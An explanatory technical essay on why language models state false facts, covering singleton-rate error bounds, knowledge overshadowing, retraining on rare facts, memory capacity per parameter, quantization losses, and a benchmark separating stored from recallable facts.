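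The minimum error rate can be very close to the actual one, as in the case of a single unknown birthday. Suppose that the text never mentions someone's birthday and the network spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the fact-checker rejects them all. The wrong dates make up half the test and the true date makes up the other half, so its misjudgement rate is 50%. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The minimum error rate is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.73%.

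### From singletons to a minimum error rate

To apply this to a whole class of facts, an auditor needs to estimate how much the training text leaves out. This is the missing mass, the probability that the next statement of a given kind concerns a fact that hasn't appeared yet. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the singleton rate, the share of statements so far that concern a fact seen exactly once.

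Suppose a small corpus has ten statements about birthdays: six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie, one about Tarrow and one about her brother. If we remove one at random and treat it as new, there is a two in ten chance that it is about Tarrow or her brother, whose birthdays the other nine statements don't cover. We therefore estimate that 20% of further birthday statements will be about someone whose birthday the corpus doesn't cover.

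If a question has no answer in the training text, and the answer follows no pattern, nothing in training can depend on that answer. Kalai and colleagues can therefore treat the true answer as if someone drew it at random after training had finished. Whatever the fact-checker does on such a question, its expected misjudgement rate is one half. Doubling that gives the question its full weight, so the model's error rate is at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With the correction terms, the theorem is

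err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to one question, and N is the number of training examples. The second term has a 2 because both the true answer and "I don't know" count as valid. The third allows for bad luck in which facts the text happened to include.

Take a corpus with 50 million statements about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 50 million is 17.73 and its square root is 7,071, so the third term is 141.4/7,071, or 0.020. The minimum error rate is therefore 17.5%, less δ. For the same singleton rate and other values of N, the result is:

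| Birthday statements (N) | Third term | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | below zero |
| 100,000 | 0.329 | below zero |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 0.042 | 15.3% |
| 50 million | 0.020 | 17.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 18.9% |

Below about 330,000 statements, the formula gives a negative minimum error rate, so a model trained on a small corpus may still make many errors. In the example with 50 million statements, a better proof couldn't raise the minimum much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be at most 20.1%.

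The 20% is a share of statements, and the share of people mentioned only once can be much higher. In the example, ten million of the 50 million statements are singletons. If the other 40 million concern two million famous people with 20 statements each, the singletons cover ten million of the twelve million people in the corpus, or 83%. The error rate in the theorem also weights each question by how often it comes up, so the rate would be much higher if users asked about everyone equally often.

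A list of singletons may also include facts the model gets right. The algorithm that achieves 20.1% memorises every birthday it has seen, even those it saw only once, and guesses only the rest. If the parish newsletter is in the corpus, the theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a wrong answer about Tarrow. Kandpal and colleagues' measurements do, because real networks did poorly on facts that appeared in only a few documents.

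The estimate also assumes that the statements are independent draws, an assumption that an auditor can easily break. Deduplication can reduce a fact from five appearances to one, creating a singleton that is not evidence about what is missing. A misspelled name can do the same. Copying has the opposite effect, because it makes one statement look like several. The obituary with the misprint about Tarrow and the three genealogy sites that repeat it should count as one statement, not four. It is safer to count before deduplication and to group pages copied from each other.

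An earlier version of the theorem would not have helped with birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) left out questions and "I don't know" answers, and its second term was 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, which cancels any singleton rate below 82%. The earlier version suits facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why.

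### Models that escape the minimum

The theorem assumes that training text contains no errors and that users' questions are like those in the text. Neither is true in practice, and Kalai and colleagues expect both differences to raise error rates. The theorem also assumes that the model is calibrated, but an uncalibrated model can have an error rate of zero.

Pre-training tends to produce calibration because a miscalibrated model can still reduce its loss. Suppose that the accepted statements make up 40% of the training text, but the model gives them a total probability of only 30%. Raising all their probabilities slightly and lowering the others to compensate would reduce the loss, at an initial rate equal to the gap, 0.10. At a minimum of the loss, no such adjustment can help, so the gap δ must be close to zero. This argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment,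 and it applies only to base models. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit the argument. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and they matched less well after reinforcement learning.

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but is poorly calibrated. Suppose that a tenth of the questions in the training text are answered that way. The model gives this response a probability of 1, while its probability in the text is 0.1, so δ is 0.9. The fact-checker rejects every true answer, which makes its misjudgement rate 45%. Doubling that rate and subtracting δ gives a minimum error rate of zero. Horokh and Rizzo work through this case in words. Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why post-training couldn't bring the error rate down to zero, although test scores that reward guessing work against it.

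A model can also avoid the minimum error rate by reciting only statements from its training data. If the missing mass is 20%, this model gives a total probability of 1 to statements that make up 80% of what people write, so δ is 0.2 and again reduces the minimum to zero. The model makes no errors because it is overconfident about facts in its training data and never states others. This suggests that a developer could reduce errors by deliberately making a model overconfident.

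### Repeating some of the facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first tested this with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then had them generate 10,000 records. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%.

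The rise in errors fits the theory, but a singleton rate of 100% would suggest that nearly every generated record should be false, and only half were. The models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose, and the theorem subtracts this miscalibration, δ, from the singleton rate. Reading a singleton rate as a predicted error rate without measuring δ could therefore be wrong by a factor of two. For a base model, δ is fairly easy to estimate by comparing the share of training samples above the probability threshold with the share of the model's own outputs above it.

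Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small pre-trained models on 10,000 invented biographies. In one T5-Small run with a singleton rate of 28%, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. The rate of false statements in freely generated biographies dropped by about 40%. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition raised the rate. Repetition at the start of training lowered it by 8% to 10%, and repetition at both stages had no benefit in any model.

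Ramesh and colleagues later ran a very similar bigram experiment with invented people, foods and places. Repetition reduced false statements only modestly, and more repetition didn't always help. Privacy noise, by contrast, steadily raised the rate of false statements, because it gave probability to combinations the model had never seen.

Even the 40% drop would do little for someone asking about Tarrow, because it came from a change in which people the model wrote about, and a user's question already sets the subject. The model generated the repeated biographies more often, so it less often stated facts it had barely learned. When Miao and Kearns asked for a particular person's details, accuracy was about the same as before the repetition, while in a model trained without repetition it kept slowly improving. They warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. They suggest repeating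 only singletons, which might help more than repeating a random selection, but they haven't tested this.

### When a common answer displaces a rare one

A model can also get a rare fact wrong because a common fact has the same form, an effect some researchers call knowledge overshadowing. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a corpus states that Brand A's shoes are red 1,000 times as often as it states that Brand B's shoes are blue. A network could learn to use the brand to predict the color, or it could take the shortcut of always predicting "red" after "shoes are".

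The shortcut barely raises the average loss. Suppose there are 1,000 statements about Brand A and one about Brand B, and the network ignores the brand and gives "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001. Its loss on the blue statement is 6.9, but its average loss over all 1,001 statements is only 0.008. Learning to use the brand would remove only that 0.008, so training is unlikely to use any of the network's capacity for it. When a user asks about Brand B, the model then answers "red" with high confidence, whereas a network that merely lacked the fact would have spread its probability over many colours.

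An auditor can look for signs of displacement without access to the training text. Liu and colleagues take 1,000 questions from a category, such as capitals or composers, and have the model produce its most probable answers to each. They then list the 20 most frequent answers, which are the model's defaults for that category. If a wrong answer about an obscure town is on the list, it has likely displaced the correct one.

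The paper's evidence that the model still stores the right answer is weaker. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, a model ranked the correct answer, "Yungay Province", 29th among its top 50 candidates, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model retains some memory of the fact. But the answer contains the town's name, so a model could produce it without having learned the fact.

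Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested displacement in stronger models in July 2026. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit two similar scientists, and added one fact to each that ruled out one of them. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity can fit Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. A model that follows the strong link between relativity and Einstein will choose wrongly. With only the two names to go on, and no web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. (Gemini had helped write the questions, which may have favoured it.)

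The researchers also asked the models about the deciding facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little thinking, answered both questions correctly for 76% of the descriptions, but still chose the wrong scientist for 19% of those. So a model can state a fact correctly when asked about it separately and still give an answer that contradicts it. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, no model had an error rate above 3.4%.

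Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to how often the training text makes each association. In their mathematical model, a language model produces the more common association if the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two, but this condition assumes much of what they want to explain. They also had no access to the training text, so they couldn't count the associations. They did test the simplest version of the idea, that models prefer the more famous person, using the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page to measure fame. But every model chose wrongly less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, chose wrongly in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others.

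A person's overall fame therefore doesn't predict displacement well. Hu and colleagues suspect that displacement depends instead on specific links, such as the one between a scientist and a prize or a university. An auditor checking for displacement would have to count how often the training text gives each answer to the same kind of question. For the shoes, the auditor would count how often "shoes are" comes before "red" and before "blue", because counting mentions of each brand would miss the cause.

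### Training on the rare facts again

Adding more text of the same kind improves accuracy on rare facts only slowly. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points as the number of matching documents increased a thousandfold, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a corpus five times as large would add perhaps 7 points, and only if it also contained five times as many documents about the rare facts.

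Liu and colleagues instead continued the pre-training of finished base models on a list of known facts. Their method, PretrainRL, is meant to make the common wrong answer less probable as well as the right one more probable. It pairs the right answer to each question with five of the model's default answers. It then applies direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to raise the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one, compared with a frozen copy of itself. The method also trains on the right answer in the ordinary way, which is essential. With preference training alone, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on PopQA fell from 13.1% to 9.7%, because a model can meet the preference objective by making the wrong answer less probable without making the right one more probable.

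| Base model | PopQA accuracy before | After ordinary training on the right answers | After PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 23.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

Ordinary training on the right answers more than doubled accuracy in the Qwen models but nearly halved it in Llama 3, so repetition alone isn't dependable. PretrainRL improved all three models. But the team trained them on PopQA's own questions, repeating the set three times, before testing them on the same benchmark. The table shows how well the models learned answers they had just seen, and even the best one got half wrong. It doesn't show that they became more reliable about other rare facts.

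The training also lowered the smaller Qwen model's score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, from 71.8% to 66.1%. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed at about 52%, and Liu and colleagues report no noticeable overall decline on general tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of material did far more damage, cutting the model's score on school mathematics problems from 83.6% to 0.5%.

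Neither of these repetition experiments tests whether rewording a rare fact several times works better than repeating the same wording. PretrainRL puts every fact into one fixed template. Miao and Kearns built their biographies from four templates, but they didn't compare fresh wording with identical copies. The results therefore don't show whether six paraphrases of the newsletter's notice about Tarrow would work better than six copies of it.

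Any such training also requires someone to have the right answer already. For Tarrow, someone must find the newsletter, and a developer who has found it could also add it to a collection that the model searches when a user asks. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy depended much less on how often a fact appeared in training when the search program found a relevant document, though the search programs themselves did slightly worse on rare facts.

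## Working out how much the weights can hold

Suppose a developer finds the parish newsletter and adds Agnes Tarrow's birthday to the training text hundreds of times. The date is no longer rare, but the model still has to store it in the same weights as everything else in the text. An auditor who suspects that a model made an error because its weights lacked room needs to know how much a weight can hold and what a model does when its weights are full.

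### Bits per parameter

Information theory measures a fact in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. Picking one of K equally likely possibilities takes log₂ K bits, so Tarrow's day and month take log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits.

In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured capacity with biographies of invented people. A program draws each person's details at random from lists of known length: 12 months, 28 days, 200 years, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 degree subjects, 263 employers and two genders. The logarithms of these numbers add up to 47.6 bits per person. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, reused the method and set out the calculation. Without a smaller term for the names, it is

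bits per parameter = N × (47.6 − L) / P

where N is the number of people, P is the number of parameters and L is the network's loss on one person's details, converted to bits. A network that spreads its probability evenly over every list has a loss of 47.6 bits and scores zero. As researchers add more people, the score stops rising at about 2 bits per parameter.

At that rate, 8 billion parameters hold 16 billion bits. At 47.6 bits per person, that is enough for the details of 336 million people, if the model stores nothing else. The figure also assumes that each person's details come up about 1,000 times in training, far more often than most real facts do.

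Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training networks on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token takes 11 bits to describe and a sequence takes 704. After training, they measured how many fewer bits it took to describe the sequences using the network's predictions than by treating every token as equally likely. Networks memorised a set completely if it was small enough to fit. As the sets grew, the total number of bits saved levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A network with 6.86 million parameters held 25.1 million bits, or about 35,700 sequences.

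The two tests count different things, which probably explains much of the gap. The random-sequence test counts every token, while the biography test counts only the names and details, although the network also has to learn the wording around them. Both figures are minimums, because training may not find the best possible weights. The amount of training also matters. When Morris and colleagues used sets of 4 million and 8 million sequences, one network stored only about 80% and 55% of its usual total, respectively. Each sequence came up roughly 500 times during training on the smaller set and 250 times on the larger, and they expect that more training would have raised both totals.

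Real training text far exceeds either capacity. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter, so even at 3.6 bits per parameter it could store less than a tenth of a bit per token.

### More facts than room

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, worked out the lowest possible error rate for a memory that is too small. In their model there are N questions, each with K possible answers, and no pattern connects the answers. The learner sees the answers to M of the questions, keeps B bits of information, and then has to answer a question picked at random from all N. Its error rate is at least

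(M/N) × δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

Here M/N is the share of questions that training covered, and δ*(B/M) is the lowest possible error rate on those questions when the memory has B/M bits for each. On other questions the learner can only guess, and a guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. δ* applies to facts that the text stated correctly, unlike the singleton bound of Kalai and colleagues, which applies only to facts missing from the text.

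To find δ*, we need to know how many bits per fact it takes to keep the error rate down to D. Rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of storage with a tolerated amount of error, gives

R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). Exact storage takes log₂ K bits. Tolerating errors saves h(D) bits, because the memory need not record where the errors fall, and D log₂(K − 1) bits, because it need not record the right answers in those places.

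Take ten possible answers and a memory of 160 bits. One answer takes 3.32 bits, so the memory holds 48 facts exactly. If we force in 96 facts, each gets 160/96, or 1.67 bits. Putting D = 0.26 into the formula gives 3.32 − 0.83 − 0.82 = 1.67, so about 26% of the answers come back wrong. If there are 200 questions in all, the minimum error rates are:

| Facts forced into 160 bits | Bits per fact | Errors on these facts | Errors over all 200 questions |
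|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3.33 | 0% | 68% |
| 96 | 1.67 | 26% | 59% |
| 200 | 0.80 | 48% | 48% |

Adding facts lowers the overall error rate, because a roughly stored answer is more likely to be right than a guess. But each fact becomes less reliable, including the 48 that the memory could have kept perfectly. Wang and colleagues point out that a learner could store some facts well and ignore the rest, so finite memory doesn't mean more training text must do harm. With 96 facts, a learner that stored 48 exactly and guessed the others would get about 53 right, while the best possible compression gets 71. However, nothing in the compressed memory distinguishes the 25 wrong answers from the right ones.

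### Adding facts to Qwen3

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen3-8B. They invented names, gave each a random digit from 0 to 9, and trained the model on these pairs using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small sets of extra weights called adapters. An adapter's rank determines its size. The table shows how often the model gave the wrong digit for a name it had trained on. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

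| Facts added | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Larger adapters could hold more facts before they failed. Errors were also less common when the answers followed a pattern. When one random digit determined the answers to ten questions, the error rate over 8,192 questions was 9.1%, compared with 44.7% when every answer was independent. Rewording the questions made errors more common. With 2,048 added facts, a related model with 32 billion parameters got 5.2% of direct questions wrong and 19.6% of paraphrased ones.

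The adapters probably had enough capacity for the facts they failed to learn. The 28,672 random digits come to about 95,000 bits, and even the rank-4 adapter has about 3 million weights, so it had to store only 0.03 bits per weight. Each fact came up just 20 times in training (ten passes over two sentences), and the adapters may have needed more repetitions. Wang and colleagues treat rank only as a rough measure of memory, and they don't claim that language models compress facts as well as the theory allows. Adding facts to a finished model also differs from pre-training, where facts compete with the rest of the text from the start.

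### Why full weights produce falsehoods and not blanks

Coarse storage doesn't by itself explain why a model gives a wrong date instead of "I don't know". In Wang and colleagues' theory, the learner can tell which questions it has seen without using any memory. In the example with 200 questions and 48 stored answers, recording which 48 questions have stored answers would take about 155 bits, nearly the whole memory. A system that uses those bits for answers instead can't recognise an unfamiliar question, so it will answer that too.

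Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculate how much memory it takes to tell facts from falsehoods. They treat fact-checking as a test of set membership, in which the facts are a small set within all plausible statements and the checker gives every statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. They assume that training has covered every fact correctly, so neither false text nor missing text can cause errors. They also assume that no pattern separates the facts from the falsehoods, so the checker must rely on memory.

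When facts are a tiny share of all statements, the memory needed per fact is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are:

bits per fact = Σ F(s) log₂(F(s) / G(s))

Here F(s) is the share of facts that get the score s, and G(s) is the share of falsehoods that get it. Suppose every fact and a share q of the falsehoods get a score of 0.99. The sum then has only one term, log₂(1/q). Each extra bit per fact halves q, and with 10 bits q is 1/1,024, so the checker accepts about one falsehood in 1,000.

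A counting argument shows where the logarithm comes from. If ten of a million statements are true and a checker accepts about 1,000, including those ten, anyone looking for the facts has to search 1,000 statements instead of a million. This is equivalent to halving the list of candidates about ten times, so the checker needs about ten bits of memory for each fact.

The theory also explains why some falsehoods get the same score as facts. Suppose the checker gave a falsehood a middling score that no fact gets. That score would identify the statement as false, so the checker could lower it to zero and reduce its loss without using more memory. The only falsehoods that keep a score above zero are therefore those that the memory can't distinguish from facts, and they get the same score as the facts. Guo and Li prove that, for cross-entropy loss, the only optimal arrangement gives all facts one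 score, a fraction of the falsehoods that same score, and all other falsehoods zero. A cut-off can't remove the remaining errors, because any cut-off low enough to accept the facts also accepts the falsehoods that share their score.

Accepting one falsehood in 1,000 leads to many errors when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. The lists for the invented biographies allow 67,200 dates of birth (12 months × 28 days × 200 years). At 10 bits per fact, the checker would accept about 66 false dates for each person along with the true one.

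The shared score depends on how often falsehoods come up in training compared with facts. If they come up equally often and the checker has 10 bits per fact, the loss is lowest at a score of 1/(1 + 1/1,024), or 99.9%. If falsehoods come up 1,000 times as often as facts, the loss is lowest at only about 51%.

A checker that may reject some true facts could use the same memory to accept far fewer falsehoods. By Guo and Li's theorem, if it may reject half of the facts, 10 bits per fact are enough for it to accept only about one in 4 million falsehoods. Cross-entropy loss discourages this because it heavily penalises giving a fact a score near zero. A developer who wants a model to abstain in this way has to reward abstention during training, when the model can still change how it uses its memory.

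### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the theory on transformers with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. The networks had to distinguish 15,145 random strings of 15 letters (the "facts") from other random strings (the false ones). Most false strings scored near zero, but some scored as high as the facts. The information in the scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the same error rates. When the researchers gave the facts more weight in training, the networks recognised them better but also accepted many more false strings. When they gave the facts little weight, the scores of both groups spread out, which the theory doesn't predict.

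They then trained adapters for the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B to recognise 10,000 numbers of 13 digits each. In some runs the numbers were random, and in others they were real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had genuine prefixes and valid check digits. In all twelve runs, the information in the scores was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Earlier pre-training made learning faster but didn't reduce the memory each ISBN needed. In one ISBN run the adapter held 3.44 bits per fact. Even an ideal checker with that much memory would accept about 9% of false ISBNs if it recognised every real one.

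These networks learned from statements labelled true or false, whereas pre-training text has no such labels. They also classified statements instead of generating them. Guo and Li's trade-off applies to the fact-checker that Kalai and colleagues built from a language model's probabilities, so choosing a better cut-off can't eliminate it. But we can't use the trade-off to calculate how often the model will generate the falsehoods that the checker accepts.

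Kalai and Vempala concluded in 2024 that there is no statistical reason for a pre-trained model to make errors about facts that appear more than once in the training text, such as references to books. This is consistent with Guo and Li's result, because their argument concerns facts missing from the text and sets no limit on memory, while Guo and Li assume that the text contains every fact but the memory is too small to hold them all. Limited memory may therefore help to explain invented references.

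Neither theory shows how much of their capacity today's models have used. Leading models encode nearly all the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so the models' errors about well-documented subjects probably don't come from a lack of capacity.

### Rules that compete with facts

A language model also needs its weights for grammar, arithmetic and other rules. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds rules to Guo and Li's model. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. A network that has learned the rule doesn't need to store that fact separately, but it still has to store who Alice's father is.

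The researchers divide what the weights retain from training into information about the rules, information about arbitrary facts, and traces of which examples happened to be in the training set. If the weights hold C bits in total and the model accepts all n arbitrary facts, the share of falsehoods it accepts is at least

2^(−(C − bits for rules − bits for traces) / n)

If 10,000 bits store 1,000 facts and nothing else, each fact gets 10 bits, and the minimum is one falsehood in 1,024. If the rules take up 3,000 of those bits, each fact gets only 7, and the minimum rises to one in 128.

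Rules probably get space in the weights first, because they improve predictions throughout the text. Guo and Li cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. The largest network, with about 253 million parameters, was about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times in training, and a network with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. Both wrote grammatical profiles with false details. Guo and Li attribute the errors to a lack of room for arbitrary facts. But the usual capacity figures come from experiments with 1,000 appearances, so the errors could also come from seeing each person only four times.

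Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on invented family-like relations. They set the cut-off for each network low enough to accept every fact, then counted the false statements it also accepted. At a fixed network size, raising the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 led to more accepted falsehoods, though the effect was smaller in larger networks. Small and medium-sized networks usually did best when trained on a mixture of arbitrary facts and facts that followed from rules, so training on more of the derived facts didn't always help.

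This method may exaggerate how much rules and facts compete for room. The lowest-scoring fact sets the cut-off, and it can be one the network should have derived from a rule. One badly learned rule could lower the cut-off so far that many falsehoods about arbitrary facts pass it, even if the network had stored those facts well. The researchers did not directly measure how many bits went to rules and how many to facts.

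### What low-precision weights lose

Developers often reduce the size of a model through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At high precision, this only slightly reduces how much information the model can hold. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained with 32-bit weights held 3.83 bits of information per weight, compared with 3.51 for networks trained with 16-bit weights.

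Paudel and Sheshappanavar studied lower precision with the invented biographies. They gave each network slightly more than it could store, then compared two ways of reducing precision: quantizing a finished 16-bit network, and training a network at low precision from the start. For networks with about 25 million parameters, they measured these capacities in bits per parameter:

| Precision of the weights | Quantized after training (best method) | Trained at low precision |
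|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.71 | 1.59 |
| 4 bits | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 3 bits | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Ternary (three possible values) | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The 16-bit network held 1.72. Quantizing it to 8 bits removed almost none of its measured capacity, but quantizing it to 4 bits removed about nine tenths. Paudel and Sheshappanavar note that other researchers' 3-bit models remain usable on ordinary language benchmarks, so a benchmark may not show such a loss. An auditor should therefore test the compressed version that users get rather than the original.

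The damage may be smaller in models with unused capacity. Networks with ternary weights from the start kept 49% of the 16-bit capacity when trained on a third as many people, compared with 9% when trained on the full number. The researchers didn't test fewer people on networks quantized after training, and their largest network had only 50 million parameters.

The networks trained with ternary weights first learned facts and then appeared to lose them. At 25 million parameters, their measured capacity ended up at one eleventh of the capacity at 16 bits, while their perplexity (a measure of prediction error computed from the loss) was only 1.58 times higher. Capacity fell when the learning rate stayed too long in a certain range. During that time, the output weights for birth month, which these networks never learned to predict, grew without limit. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar lowered the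 learning rate only in the last tenth of training, capacity rose from 0.16 to 0.41.

The networks may have lost less knowledge than these figures suggest. The capacity formula adds up the loss on all of a person's details, so very confident wrong predictions of the month can cancel the credit for a correct university or city. The networks' other predictions had not changed, and a compression-based measure showed no drop. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much of the decline was lost knowledge.

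### Estimating the capacity of a closed model

Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, so an auditor can't multiply the number of parameters by 2 bits. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates a closed model's size from how well it answers factual questions. Li assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from common knowledge to the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. The estimates rely on results from 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, where each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

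The estimates are rough. Their 90% range extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, so GPT-5.5's score of 82.6% is consistent with anywhere from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Refusals also lower the estimates, because they score the same as wrong answers. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is about a quarter of the estimate for the older Opus 4.5, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model.

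The way the questions were chosen probably strengthens the link between model size and score. Li used six reference models of increasing size to sort the questions by difficulty, and dropped about 15% because a weaker model had answered correctly where a stronger one had failed. The score also depends on how well a model recalls what is stored in its weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 points higher when it generated thinking before answering, although thinking doesn't change the weights.

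Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored no better on the test than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small new models have quickly caught up with large old ones. So better training methods don't seem to have made room for many more facts per parameter. Even the best models answered only about 22% to 28% of the questions at the most obscure level.

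To investigate a particular fact, an auditor can put the same question to models of several sizes that the same developer trained on the same text. If only the larger ones answer correctly, lack of room is a plausible cause of the smaller ones' failures. Another possible cause is that larger networks need fewer appearances of a fact to learn it, as they did in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

### Keeping facts outside the weights

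A developer whose model lacks room can train a larger one or store the facts elsewhere. The details of the 336 million invented people would fill a model with 8 billion parameters, which occupies 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Those details amount to only 2 gigabytes, so a plain table would be much smaller than the model, even with the names added. The table would return every detail exactly, and an empty result for anyone it doesn't contain. According to Guo and Li's theorem, storing the facts in weights so that they also rule out everyone else takes a great deal of memory.

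All three theoretical papers describe such external memory as a way around the limit. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program looks for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can copy a fact instead of recalling it. Guo and Li also see a case for extra training on arbitrary facts, which tends to make the network use more of its memory for them. By Xu and colleagues' accounting, though, the network can't then use that memory for rules.

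As Wang and colleagues point out, retrieval moves the difficulty to finding and checking the documents. A search that finds only the misprinted obituary will still lead the model to give Tarrow's birthday as 6 October. Long prompts also cause errors. Wang and colleagues put many invented facts into a prompt and asked, in different words, about those near the middle. The models made more errors as the number of facts grew. A developer should therefore give the model a few relevant documents, not everything the search finds.

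## Testing whether a fact is stored but cannot be recalled

Before enlarging a model or adding a database, a developer should check whether the weights already store Agnes Tarrow's birthday but the question does not elicit it.

Calderon and colleagues designed a test for this that also works on closed models. It compares a model's output when given the original passage with its output when given only a question.

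### Ten tasks for each fact

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object that appears later in the passage. In one passage, three former members of Friends Again form the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band is the subject and Paterson is the object. A direct question asks for the object (who was the bassist?), and a reverse question asks for the subject (which band did Paterson form with the three?).

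Two of the ten tasks test encoding. In one, the model gets the passage up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it, much as in pre-training. In the other, the same passage ends in a question about the missing name, because a chat model might continue the sentence in some other sensible way. Four closed-book questions test knowledge. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one question worded like the passage and one in everyday wording. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of those questions.

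Repeating this with other facts requires objects that the passage narrows to one answer, that a reader couldn't guess and that won't change over time. Reverse questions need particular care because they can have several answers. Many films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, for example, so a question about one of them has to include another detail, such as the director's name. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the questions and check them against web searches, and they dropped a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous.

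The model answers every question eight times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and a second model marks the answers. The grade for a question is

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

which leaves out refusals and answers that are too vague to mark. A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it *knows* the fact if it passes all four closed-book questions. The auditor asks the closed-book questions with thinking off and again with thinking on, where thinking means intermediate text that the model generates before its answer. The encoding tasks always run with thinking off, since a model could otherwise work out the answer from other facts. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

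| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

To profile Tarrow's birthday, an auditor would cut off her encyclopedia entry after "was born on" and have the model continue it. Suppose it produces 9 October 1887 in seven of eight attempts, which is enough to count the date as encoded. The model then answers the two direct questions about her birthday correctly six and five times, so it passes both, and an ordinary quiz that asked only for her date of birth would find no error. But when the auditor asks which Leeds dye chemist was born on 9 October 1887, the model names her once in one wording and never in the other, so without thinking it doesn't count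 as knowing the fact. With thinking on, it passes the direct questions again and names her six and five times in the reverse ones, which makes the profile "recall with thinking". If the last score had been four out of eight, the grade would have been exactly 0.5 and the profile would have been a recall failure.

### What the models stored and what they recalled

Calderon and colleagues profiled 13 models, including the leading ones of 2025. The table shows the percentage of facts in each category for five of the 13.

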